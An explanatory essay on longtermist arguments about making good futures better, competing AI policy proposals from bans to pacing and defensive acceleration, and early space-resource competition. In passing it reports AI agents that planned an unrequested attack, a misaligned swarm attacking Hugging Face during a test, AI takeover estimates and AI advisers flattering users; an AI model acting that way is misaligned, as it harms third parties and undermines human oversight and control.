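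This result depends on multiplying the scores. If value were their average instead, a typical future would be about 58 percent as good as the best one in a thousand. The result also assumes that the scores are independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably answer other moral questions well too. If the five scores always rose and fell together, about 13 percent of futures, instead of 1.5 percent, would be at least half as good as the best. The example shows how MacAskill's low figure could be right, but it is not evidence that the real future works this way.

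### How demanding different moral views are

How close an ordinary good world is to the best possible one depends partly on how much value extra happy lives add. If they always add the same amount, a paradise that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, because it would leave every other reachable galaxy unused. If some ways of using energy and matter also create far more wellbeing than others, a civilisation that settled every reachable galaxy would still have to find one of the best ways and use it almost everywhere to come close to the best.

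This view implies that we should give up a guaranteed utopia in our own solar system for a 0.001 percent chance of the best future and a 99.999 percent chance of extinction. Many people will find that absurd. We can avoid this implication by saying that value has a ceiling, so that a large, happy civilisation is already close to the best possible. On a person-affecting view, leaving other galaxies empty is not a loss at all.

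Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a ceiling helps less than it seems. If it applies to the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly. Each extra human life then adds about as much as the one before, just as it would without a ceiling.

The ceiling could instead apply only to what humanity adds. But suppose good and bad things have separate ceilings, and one happy solar system would get halfway to the ceiling on good. A civilisation spread across billions of galaxies would easily reach that ceiling, but one solar system's worth of misery within it would cancel at least half of the good.

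We could avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. A great future would then be much easier to reach, but the view would have another strange result. A future with a million galaxies of joy and a million galaxies of equally intense misery would be no better than extinction, and adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible moral views are easy to satisfy. They are probably right that every view that limits how good a future can be has some odd results. But the demanding views can favour giving up a guaranteed utopia for a 0.001 percent chance of something better, which is at least as odd, so those results are a weak reason to prefer the demanding views.

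Someone who is unsure which view is right could average the values the views give to a future. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing on one view and 80 percent as much as the best future on two others. A person who found all three equally likely would value it at about 53 percent. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give more influence to views on which more is at stake, which favours the demanding views, but they call such comparisons between views "very thorny".

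### Whether people would come to agree

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines whether future people would similarly work out what is best and pursue it.

There are some reasons for hope. Moral views on slavery, women's rights and democracy have improved in much of the world. Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual and logical errors, which cause many moral disagreements. People with more money than they could enjoy might also spend the excess on others.

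Moorhouse and MacAskill still doubt that most people will agree on what to value. Almost everyone values health and wealth today because they help with nearly any goal, but the futures people want could differ widely as they pursue their separate goals further. People who suffered discrimination could also protest and strike, but chickens cannot, and digital minds would not if their designers had made them enjoy serving.

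Good advice helps only if people want to follow it, and politicians tend to choose advisers who already share their outlook. Great wealth has not made people very generous either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 percent of what they would earn at a 5 percent return.

Objective moral truths, if they exist, might seem so alien that people would ignore them. If they don't exist, people who start with different values have little reason to reach the same conclusions, however long they think.

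MacAskill once thought a surviving civilisation would achieve less than 1 percent of its potential. According to *Convergence and Compromise*, he raised this to nearly 10 percent after hearing some of the arguments for hope, then settled on 5 to 10 percent. The size of the problem depends heavily on this figure, which nobody can measure. If the chance of survival is 80 percent, perfecting the future would do about 400 times as much good as removing all risk to survival if a surviving civilisation would otherwise achieve 1 percent of its potential, but only 36 times as much if it would achieve 10 percent.

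### Trade between people who disagree

People who never agree about what is valuable could still trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. If one group valued bliss and another valued wisdom, they could create beings with both. Superintelligent negotiators might find such deals and make them enforceable.

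Trade is harder between people who want the same resources for different purposes. Two groups that each want to devote every galaxy to their own god have little to offer each other. The same is true of two groups that want to fill the universe with the best possible experience but disagree about what that experience is.

Some people might make threats instead of trading. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her his galaxies. Bob is then worse off than if he had never met her, whether or not he gives in. A few threats carried out on a large scale could destroy much of the value of the future, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

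Concentrated power is another obstacle, because people whose values would improve the future may have nothing to bargain with. Majorities can do similar harm by banning something that a minority values highly. An early lock-in could also prevent bargaining altogether, for example if the first people able to make their values permanent did so without examining them.

Preventing threats could mean concentrating power. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* worries that rival powers expanding into space would fight, threaten each other and waste resources. The commenter would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligence together and align it to "the good". This would make threats between them less likely, but if the shared system were aligned to a mistaken idea of the good, it might be impossible to correct.

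### When more is not better

People who give priority to preventing suffering do not assume that a larger civilisation is better. They can argue that nobody is harmed if a planet has no happy people on it, whereas a being in agony needs help. Settlers might take factory farming to other planets or create trillions of digital servants capable of suffering, and a civilisation that filled the galaxy could contain billions of times as much misery as Earth does now. Researchers call the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale an s-risk.

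Suppose a civilisation uses a share b of its resources in ways that cause misery and the rest in ways that cause happiness. If a unit of misery counts w times as much as a unit of happiness, the value of each unit of resources is

(1 − b) − w × b,

which is positive only if b is below 1/(1 + w).

| Weight on misery compared with happiness (w) | Share of resources causing misery at which the future becomes worse than nothing |
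|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

Doubling the size of the civilisation doubles the total, whether positive or negative, so expansion is good below these limits and bad above them.

MacAskill estimates that suffering deserves about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. He also expects people to miss chances to create happiness more often than they create misery, and thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. He therefore suspects that making good futures better is the higher priority, though he is "far from certain".

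His weights, put into the formula, make the future worth having if less than about a tenth to a fifth of its resources are used in ways that cause misery. The share seems likely to be below that in a civilisation able to produce whatever it wants without pain. But people already accept factory farming because it makes meat cheaper, and they might treat digital minds no better than farm animals.

Some people go further than MacAskill and hold that the value of happiness has an upper limit but the badness of misery does not. On this view, a civilisation that devotes a fixed share of its resources to misery, however small, will be worse than nothing if it grows large enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views may favour extinction. But someone who thinks an empty universe would be better can still think it wrong to kill people to bring one about, and MacAskill himself says that good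 outcomes are only part of morality.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) assumes that flourishing, the value of the future if civilisation survives, is positive. If flourishing were −10 percent, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 100 percent would lower the expected value from −8 to −10 percent. Improving the future would still help, so people who put reducing suffering first can share some of MacAskill's priorities, such as preventing threats and protecting digital minds.

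### Whether a likely AI takeover reverses the priority

In MacAskill's model, flourishing is a larger problem than survival whenever the chance of surviving is higher than the expected value of the future if we survive, measured as a fraction of the best future's value. The table shows the gain from completely solving each problem, in percentage points of the best future's value.

| Chance of surviving | Value if we survive | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from making every surviving future the best | Second gain divided by the first |
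|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90 | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 90% | 45 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so they should put survival first even if they accept MacAskill's figure of 10 percent for how much of their potential survivors would achieve. Someone who sees a 50 percent risk of takeover should also put survival first if they think solving alignment would almost guarantee a wonderful future. If they instead expect survivors to achieve only a tenth of their potential, they should put improving the survivors' future first.

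Forethought also argues that a world saved from catastrophe may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and would otherwise reach 19 percent of its potential, while a badly run one has a 38 percent risk and would otherwise reach 1 percent. The averages are 20 percent risk and 10 percent flourishing, as in the original example. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance (0.38 divided by 0.4) that the world is badly run. On average, the saved world would reach only 1.9 percent of its potential. This is a fair point about worlds that stay badly run, but a narrow escape might persuade people to reform.

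### Whether anyone can improve the distant future

Nobody can solve either problem completely, so comparing small improvements is a better guide to where money should go. With survival at 80 percent and flourishing at 10 percent, one percentage point of flourishing is worth eight times as much as one point of survival. Survival would be the better investment if the same money bought more than eight times as many points of survival as of flourishing.

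MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his programme. A company can pay for alignment research on its own, but protecting digital minds would probably require laws, and the owners of those minds might oppose such laws. Future AI may also be much better than us at solving these problems, which would make early work less valuable. Forethought concedes that a new field might take years to produce results and that superintelligence could arrive first.

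*The case for trying to make good futures better*, by a Forethought employee, discusses the more basic objection that we may be as powerless to improve the distant future as cave dwellers were to improve the twenty-first century. It replies that, unlike cave dwellers, we may soon make decisions that last, such as who controls advanced AI. This is a good reply if lock-in is near. Otherwise, later generations can undo our successes as well as our mistakes, and preventing extinction is a safer way to help them.

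In Forethought's online *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader asked why we should aim for the best future if we will probably miss it. The reader compared society to a ship and suggested improving the ship so that it reliably reaches better waters, instead of steering for one small island. Much of what MacAskill recommends, such as preventing dictatorship, would also make society more likely to reach a better future in general. Moorhouse added in the thread that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could still contain far more joy and freedom than people have ever had.

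### The long reflection and viatopia

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. Waiting even a thousand years would put only a tiny share of the galaxies out of reach, and people could still cure diseases in the meantime.

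Stopping impatient people from leaving would be harder. It might require a world authority, which could refuse to give up its power when the reflection ended. People might still disagree after centuries of thought, or become so afraid of moral mistakes that they suppress the freedom they need to find better answers.

MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for any state of society that can guide itself towards a near-best future. He expects it to have very little existential risk, room for many moral views, many possible futures still open and careful ways of making big decisions. The long reflection is one possible version. Unlike a utopia, a viatopia does not require anyone to know the best future in advance, which is sensible given how often people have been wrong about morality. But a viatopia works only if people act on what they learn, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most would. People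 who prioritise preventing suffering might also want to rule out some terrible futures permanently rather than keep every option open.

One participant in the discussion thread wanted to pause AI development immediately, partly to give people more time to study these questions. Another replied that a later pause might do ten times as much good, once AI could help study them. That benefit depends on AI giving honest moral advice, and Moorhouse thinks it may be hard to train a system to do this. People often disagree about what good moral reasoning is, so a system might learn to tell them what they want to hear.

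## What each view asks of AI research and regulation

Proposals for AI policy depend on what their supporters believe about the danger, the value of extra time and the behaviour of rivals. People who think nobody can make a superintelligence safe with present methods want a ban on building one. Those who think researchers could make one safe with more time want to slow development. Those who doubt the danger, or fear that a rival will build one first, want to move quickly. Another group wants to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones.

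### A ban

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, no matter who built it. If they are right, winning the race to build it is worthless, and a careful company is hardly safer than a careless one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose a treaty under which countries would gather their most powerful AI chips where international inspectors could monitor them. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 outside this system. They would also ban publishing research that makes powerful AI cheaper to build. If a country refused to shut down a forbidden data centre, other countries would have to be ready to destroy the data centre.

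The limit is so low because better methods reduce the number of chips needed. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41 after five years. Banning research would slow this, but the ban would be harder to enforce than the limit because ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

*AI breakout time* suggests borrowing from the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. Inspectors would not need to prevent every violation if cheating took long enough for other countries to notice and respond. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because nobody knows how much time a new training method might save, whereas physicists know how fast a centrifuge enriches uranium.

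In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. People can sign the statement without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. But researchers' estimates of the risk run from under 1 percent to over 25 percent, so they may not agree for decades, and the statement does not specify who would decide when they had.

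Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put a stricter version before Congress in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that many, so the pause would cover most leading models since 2023.

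Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the department could disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, and that some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that the definition would be hard to apply, because computers have long surpassed people at particular tasks and regulators would have to decide when a system had surpassed them at too many.

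If developers could soon make superintelligence safe, and it then prevented most deaths, tens of millions of people would die needlessly for each year that a ban delayed it. Specialised medical AI might prevent some of those deaths if the rules allowed scientists enough computing power to train it.

One objection is that China or another rival would cheat. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that no leader who understood the danger would want to, because he would die with everyone else. Their answer holds only if leaders share their near-certainty of extinction. A leader who saw a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of ruling the world might well take the gamble.

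Others doubt that a halt could hold even if governments wanted one. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that nobody can uninvent knowledge, and that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop it. It cites the cheap drone, among other examples, which changed the war in Ukraine faster than any treaty could regulate it. Unlike a drone, however, a leading AI model is beyond what a hobbyist can build, at least for now. Controlling how AI is used may also come too late. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori argues on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI that the world must restrict the development of powerful AI, not its deployment. The attack on Hugging Face supports his argument, because it happened during a test.

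A ban would also give its enforcers great power, and they might keep it in place after the danger had passed. This concern is weaker while training requires large data centres, because inspecting them is much less intrusive than reading everyone's messages. With a limit of eight chips, however, inspectors would also have to visit universities and ordinary businesses. Making the ban expire unless governments renewed it would make an endless halt less likely, but one impatient government could then end the ban too early.

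### Pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research. These tools would give governments the option to slow this research later if they chose to.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the letter's premises. It found good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less evidence about how far this would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. IFP therefore proposes an "if-then" rule. Experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky. If a company's research crossed that threshold, the government would encourage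 it to move computing power and staff to spreading the use of existing AI or making further research safer.

This rule would have few downsides if the danger never appeared, but a company might cross the threshold before anyone agreed that it had. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* likewise argues for gaining the ability to restrain AI, and says even a limited or temporary restraint could help a great deal. It also says advocates should accept that they may later learn that a particular restraint would do more harm than good.

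Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, to check its training as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down. Third, the United States would seek an agreement with China. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

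He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Access was not enough at Silicon Valley Bank, where Federal Reserve supervisors identified serious weaknesses before the bank failed in 2023 but did not make it fix them in time. Amodei's November proposals would partly address this problem by letting the authorities block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes another safeguard from an earlier Anthropic proposal, a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies cannot choose the most lenient one.

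Amodei also wants a legal wait of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve the next one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI calls the proposed waits "too fast". His view is supported by the fact that if AI could otherwise build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would still allow four generations a year. A company might also avoid the wait by making many improvements, each too small to trigger it.

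### Four ways to set the pace

The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, whose estimates Gan used. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes four options, which the government could mostly introduce in order of difficulty.

The first is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Auditors could check this fairly easily, and companies would keep earning money. But their engineers could still find ways to run models more efficiently, and the companies might produce training data in advance to use when the pause ended.

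The second option sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the safety work. A company that disguised its best ideas as safety research would then give them to its competitors. But companies might keep their most advanced methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The Project would therefore start by requiring about 5 percent for safety research and raise that share if the research proved useful.

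The third option lets companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would allow about one new generation every nine months, a far stricter limit than Amodei's. It would slow progress most if AI were speeding up its own development, so people who doubt this will happen should expect little slowdown. The public would also get to use new models before companies used them to build the next generation.

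The fourth option caps the existential risk that each company may create, for example at 1 percent a month. Independent assessors would estimate the risk, and a company that made its systems safer could be allowed to develop them faster. The AI Futures Project considers this the best option if governments can run it well. A cap of 1 percent a month is still very high compared with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

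A monthly cap also does not limit total risk, which grows the longer companies stay at the cap. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 40 percent after 17 months (1 − e^(−0.51)) and 59 percent after 30. The rule therefore needs a limit on cumulative risk too. Gan's tests of pacing rules showed that this limit and a short deadline may be impossible to meet together if safety research achieves little.

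If AI turned out to be safe without pacing, a year of pacing would deprive people of up to a year of its benefits, though they could keep using existing models in the meantime. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, pacing would only postpone the disaster. In the AI Futures Project's own example, pacing by the United States alone still leaves about a 40 percent chance of an AI takeover, down from 75 percent. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that shifting computing power from customers to safety research could reduce that 75 percent chance to 51 percent without slowing AI.

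### Objections to pacing

The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies are four to eight months behind American ones, but would need about a year to catch up if the American companies stopped. Much Chinese progress comes from copying American methods and training on the answers of American models, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. The United States could also speed up again if China came close. These are reasonable replies to the objection that slowing down would let China win, but they justify only about a year of delay. They also depend on American officials knowing how close China was.

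The Project's point about theft is stronger. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined government, so if they race to build a superintelligence, China might steal it almost immediately. Pacing development so that companies have time to improve their security could even increase the American lead.

An agreement between the US and China could delay superintelligence by years or decades. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two governments delay it from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers think people can only delay superintelligence until the world is ready, not prevent it.

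Amodei would seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. The chip restrictions give Americans time to slow down, but they also give China a reason to distrust the offer. Rivals can still make deals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their nuclear missiles during the Cold War.

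Pacing also creates power that somebody could abuse. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but ignores the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to write the rules and keep smaller ones out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts the companies themselves and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

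The AI Futures Project worries that an official could give a company he disliked a bad risk score, and nobody could prove that he was biased. Fixed shares of computing power would apply equally to everyone, so favouritism would be easier to spot. Two of the Project's researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, think judging models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably predict a model's dangers, and companies might continue "with a stamp of approval". Fixed rules therefore seem the better choice until risk assessors have shown that they can judge models reliably.

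### Speed

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen argues that AI has no more will of its own than a toaster, and that companies should build it as fast as they can. He would let people share AI models freely, punish misuse under existing laws and use AI for defence. He suspects that some companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that keep out competitors.

That suspicion is reasonable, but the toaster is a bad analogy. OpenAI's agents did not have to be alive to plan an attack that nobody had asked for. A machine can pursue a harmful goal without wanting anything in the way a person does.

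Musk's argument that nobody can stop AI is partly true, but it would be more accurate to say that governments have not agreed to stop it. If one company stops, the others can continue, and according to Fudan University, Anthropic has argued that a pause by a single laboratory would achieve much less than a coordinated one. Governments, however, have means that Musk does not. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and the data centres that use them are too large to hide easily.

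The Trump administration favours speed mainly because it sees AI as a contest with China. Trump has rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In January 2025 he revoked an order that required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Developing AI quickly requires few measures beyond such lawsuits, faster permits for data centres and power plants, and a federal law overriding stricter state ones. Advocates can also argue that this approach avoids a powerful new regulator or a permanent ban. But if they are wrong about the danger, everyone could die. Their best reply is that slowing down could let an authoritarian government build superintelligence first. That is a serious danger, but building it first helps only if the developer can control it and keep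 others from stealing it.

Ignoring the public's worries could also slow AI down. Landes reports that American communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures in November 2026 and passed about 33 that restricted the centres. Voters worried mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. IFP fears that anger about AI will lead to badly designed rules, such as broad bans on data centres, which would delay medical uses without making the most dangerous research safer. People who want AI to advance quickly therefore also have reason to support a few well-aimed rules.

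### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed an alternative in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it "d/acc", for defensive acceleration. He argues that societies can more easily stay both free and safe when defending is easier than attacking, so people should speed up protective technologies. His examples include air filters, vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true.

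Suppose each person with a new virus infects three others. If filters and vaccines prevented 70 percent of these infections, each person would infect 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak would die out. This would not require watching every laboratory, so defence can replace some of the policing that Bostrom thought a vulnerable world might need.

Most of this programme requires money rather than enforcement. Governments could offer prizes, buy vaccines in advance and set standards for the air in public buildings. If the feared pandemic never came, people would still catch fewer colds, so little would be lost by preparing for it.

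The main difficulty is that AI may advance faster than people can build defences. Companies release new models every few months, while fitting air filters in every school could take a decade. A superintelligence might also find a way around any defence. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin responded by suggesting legal liability for harm and an emergency brake. Large AI chips would need fresh permission every week from several international bodies, which could withhold it to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Permission would cover all the chips or none, so the bodies could not favour one country or company. They could still threaten to stop everyone, and a government that distrusted them might secretly make chips without the brake.

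### What each view would fund

Few advocates have published complete research budgets, so the priorities below are mostly inferences from their arguments.

| Research | Ban | Pacing | Speed | Defensive acceleration | Would both optimists and precautionary people fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Yes, without building stronger models | Top priority | Enough to make products reliable | Yes | Yes, for current models |
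| Testing | To find forbidden systems | To decide when to proceed | Voluntary | Yes, with public results | Yes, for cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Biological defence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Top priority | Yes |
| AI for medicine | Specialised systems only | Yes, especially with existing models | Top priority | Mainly vaccines and early detection | Yes, for specialised systems |
| Better collective judgement | To decide when a ban should end | To use the extra time well | Mostly left to markets | High priority | Partly |
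| Sharing of gains | Less urgent without superintelligence | Yes | Mostly through growth and cheaper goods | Through wide access to technology | Partly |

The two sides agree most clearly on biological defence. It helps against natural diseases, terrorists and a hostile AI, and people can support it without first estimating the chance of extinction. The two sides agree almost as much on testing AI systems, although they would disagree about who could act on a bad result.

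The two views only partly agree on alignment research. A company wants its agents to stay within their instructions because customers will not pay for agents that attack third parties. A more obedient model is also more useful, so alignment research can bring in money for building the next one. Supporters of a ban therefore have reason to fund research on existing models and to object when companies use the results to develop AI faster.

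The two views unexpectedly agree on medicine. Under the AI Futures Project's second option, medical researchers and other customers would get at least 70 percent of the leading companies' computing power. Pacing would delay the strongest models, but it could give scientists more access to existing ones. That access might help someone who is ill now more than a slightly better model next year would.

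Forecasting, fact-checking and ways for large groups to deliberate can improve collective judgement. Moorhouse and MacAskill would want better judgement in order to improve the long-run future, and supporters of a ban need it to decide when the danger has passed. People disagree more about sharing the gains from AI through taxes or public ownership, because their positions depend on their politics as well as their view of AI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes measures that make sense despite uncertainty about AI's future, which seems the right test for what to fund first.

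### What governments and companies had done by December 2026

| Measure in 2026 | View it mostly reflects |
|---|---|
| The US Commerce Department forces Anthropic to suspend its most capable models (June) | Precaution, applied to one company |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models (September) | Pacing |
| Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September) | Speed, with some outside checks |
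| The United States and China agree on a hotline for AI incidents (September) | Pacing, as a first step towards cooperation |
| Sanders and Casar introduce their bill (September) | Ban |
| Google releases four Gemini 4 models (October and November) | Speed |
| OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence (November) | Pacing |
| Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks (November) | Pacing |

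The June suspension shows that the US government can stop a model. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and it noted that people could already reproduce the flaw in rival systems. The Australian Institute of International Affairs takes this episode as evidence against a pause, but it seems to be better evidence against stopping one company at a time.

The September accord calls for companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump described it as an agreement to "self-police" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment, but it could make later rules easier to introduce. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposes, and Anthropic has begun working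 with some evaluators.

Binding rules for advanced AI exist mainly outside US federal law. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Both laws leave companies free to build stronger models, so they are closer to cautious support for fast development than to limiting its pace.

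OpenAI's November proposal goes further than the accord. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would rise as safeguards improved. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Like the October 2025 statement, the proposal sets conditions, but it does not require broad scientific agreement or public support.

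OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a random pick from ten equally likely options. Perplexity is easy to compare but a weak measure of danger, because training a model to act on its own can make it more dangerous without improving its predictions. OpenAI would also use other tests. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can still monitor a model's behaviour.

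Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses new frontier models to help improve the next generation. That would allow up to 26 generations a year, so it can only be a trial of the longer wait Amodei wants. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is short compared with the year or two he thinks safety research needs, and Google's releases show that rivals do not have to wait.

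Anthropic's lobbying has also fallen short of what Amodei's essays call for. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says that the only federal bill the company had backed was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says that states should be free to pass stricter rules, and that companies that obey the rules should still be open to lawsuits for carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Bullock suggests testing Anthropic by writing Amodei's principles into a bill and seeing whether the company supports it.

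The Sanders and Casar bill was still in committee in late November, and Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, but Trump could veto a ban, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A law requiring outside audits would probably have a better chance, because Trump and six of the largest companies have accepted audits in principle.

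## Who may claim resources in space

The laws and proposals above mostly concern what companies may build on Earth. Countries have agreed far less about what anyone may take from space, although nearly all the resources humanity could ever use are there. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and probes might reach billions of other galaxies.

### How a lead could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a country or company could make a temporary technological lead permanent by industrialising space first. They compare this to Russia, which expanded its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Russia has had several revolutions since, but it is still powerful largely because of that land. A leader in space might not have to fight anyone, because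 it could become too rich for other countries to resist while they stayed as rich as before.

Some writers think the first settlers of a star system could probably defend it against later arrivals, so the first division of the stars might last indefinitely.

Jordan Stone, who warned about galactic disasters, describes three stages of competition: for Earth, for the Sun's energy and for the galaxy. He guesses that the first will decide about 70 percent of the long-run future and the second about 30 percent. He thinks the third hardly matters because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could stop rivals from leaving the solar system. If he is right, rules for mining asteroids and collecting sunlight are more urgent than rules for distant stars.

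The value of a head start depends on how fast space industry can copy itself. Suppose two rivals start with equally large factories, double them every d years and stop when together they have taken all the Sun's power. If one starts t years earlier, its factories will stay 2^(t/d) times as large as the other's.

| Time to double | Leader's final share after a one-year head start | Leader's final share after a five-year head start |
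|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 53% | 67% |
| 1 year | 67% | 97% |
| 3 months | 94% | Over 99.99% |

Nobody yet knows which row is realistic. Stone imagines a leader who invests $500 million and a rival who starts four years later. Stone assumes that the leader's solar collectors would multiply 80-fold in those four years, so the rival would need $40 billion to catch up.

### Whether the leader would stay ahead

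The table leaves out trade, copying and interference, any of which could help the rival. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines the first two, starting with growth on Earth. If AI makes larger economies grow faster, an economy that starts with output Y0 might follow

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − k × Y0 × t),

where k sets the speed. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40. When the first reaches 6,000, the second has reached only about 118, so the leader's share of their combined output has risen from 60 to 98 percent.

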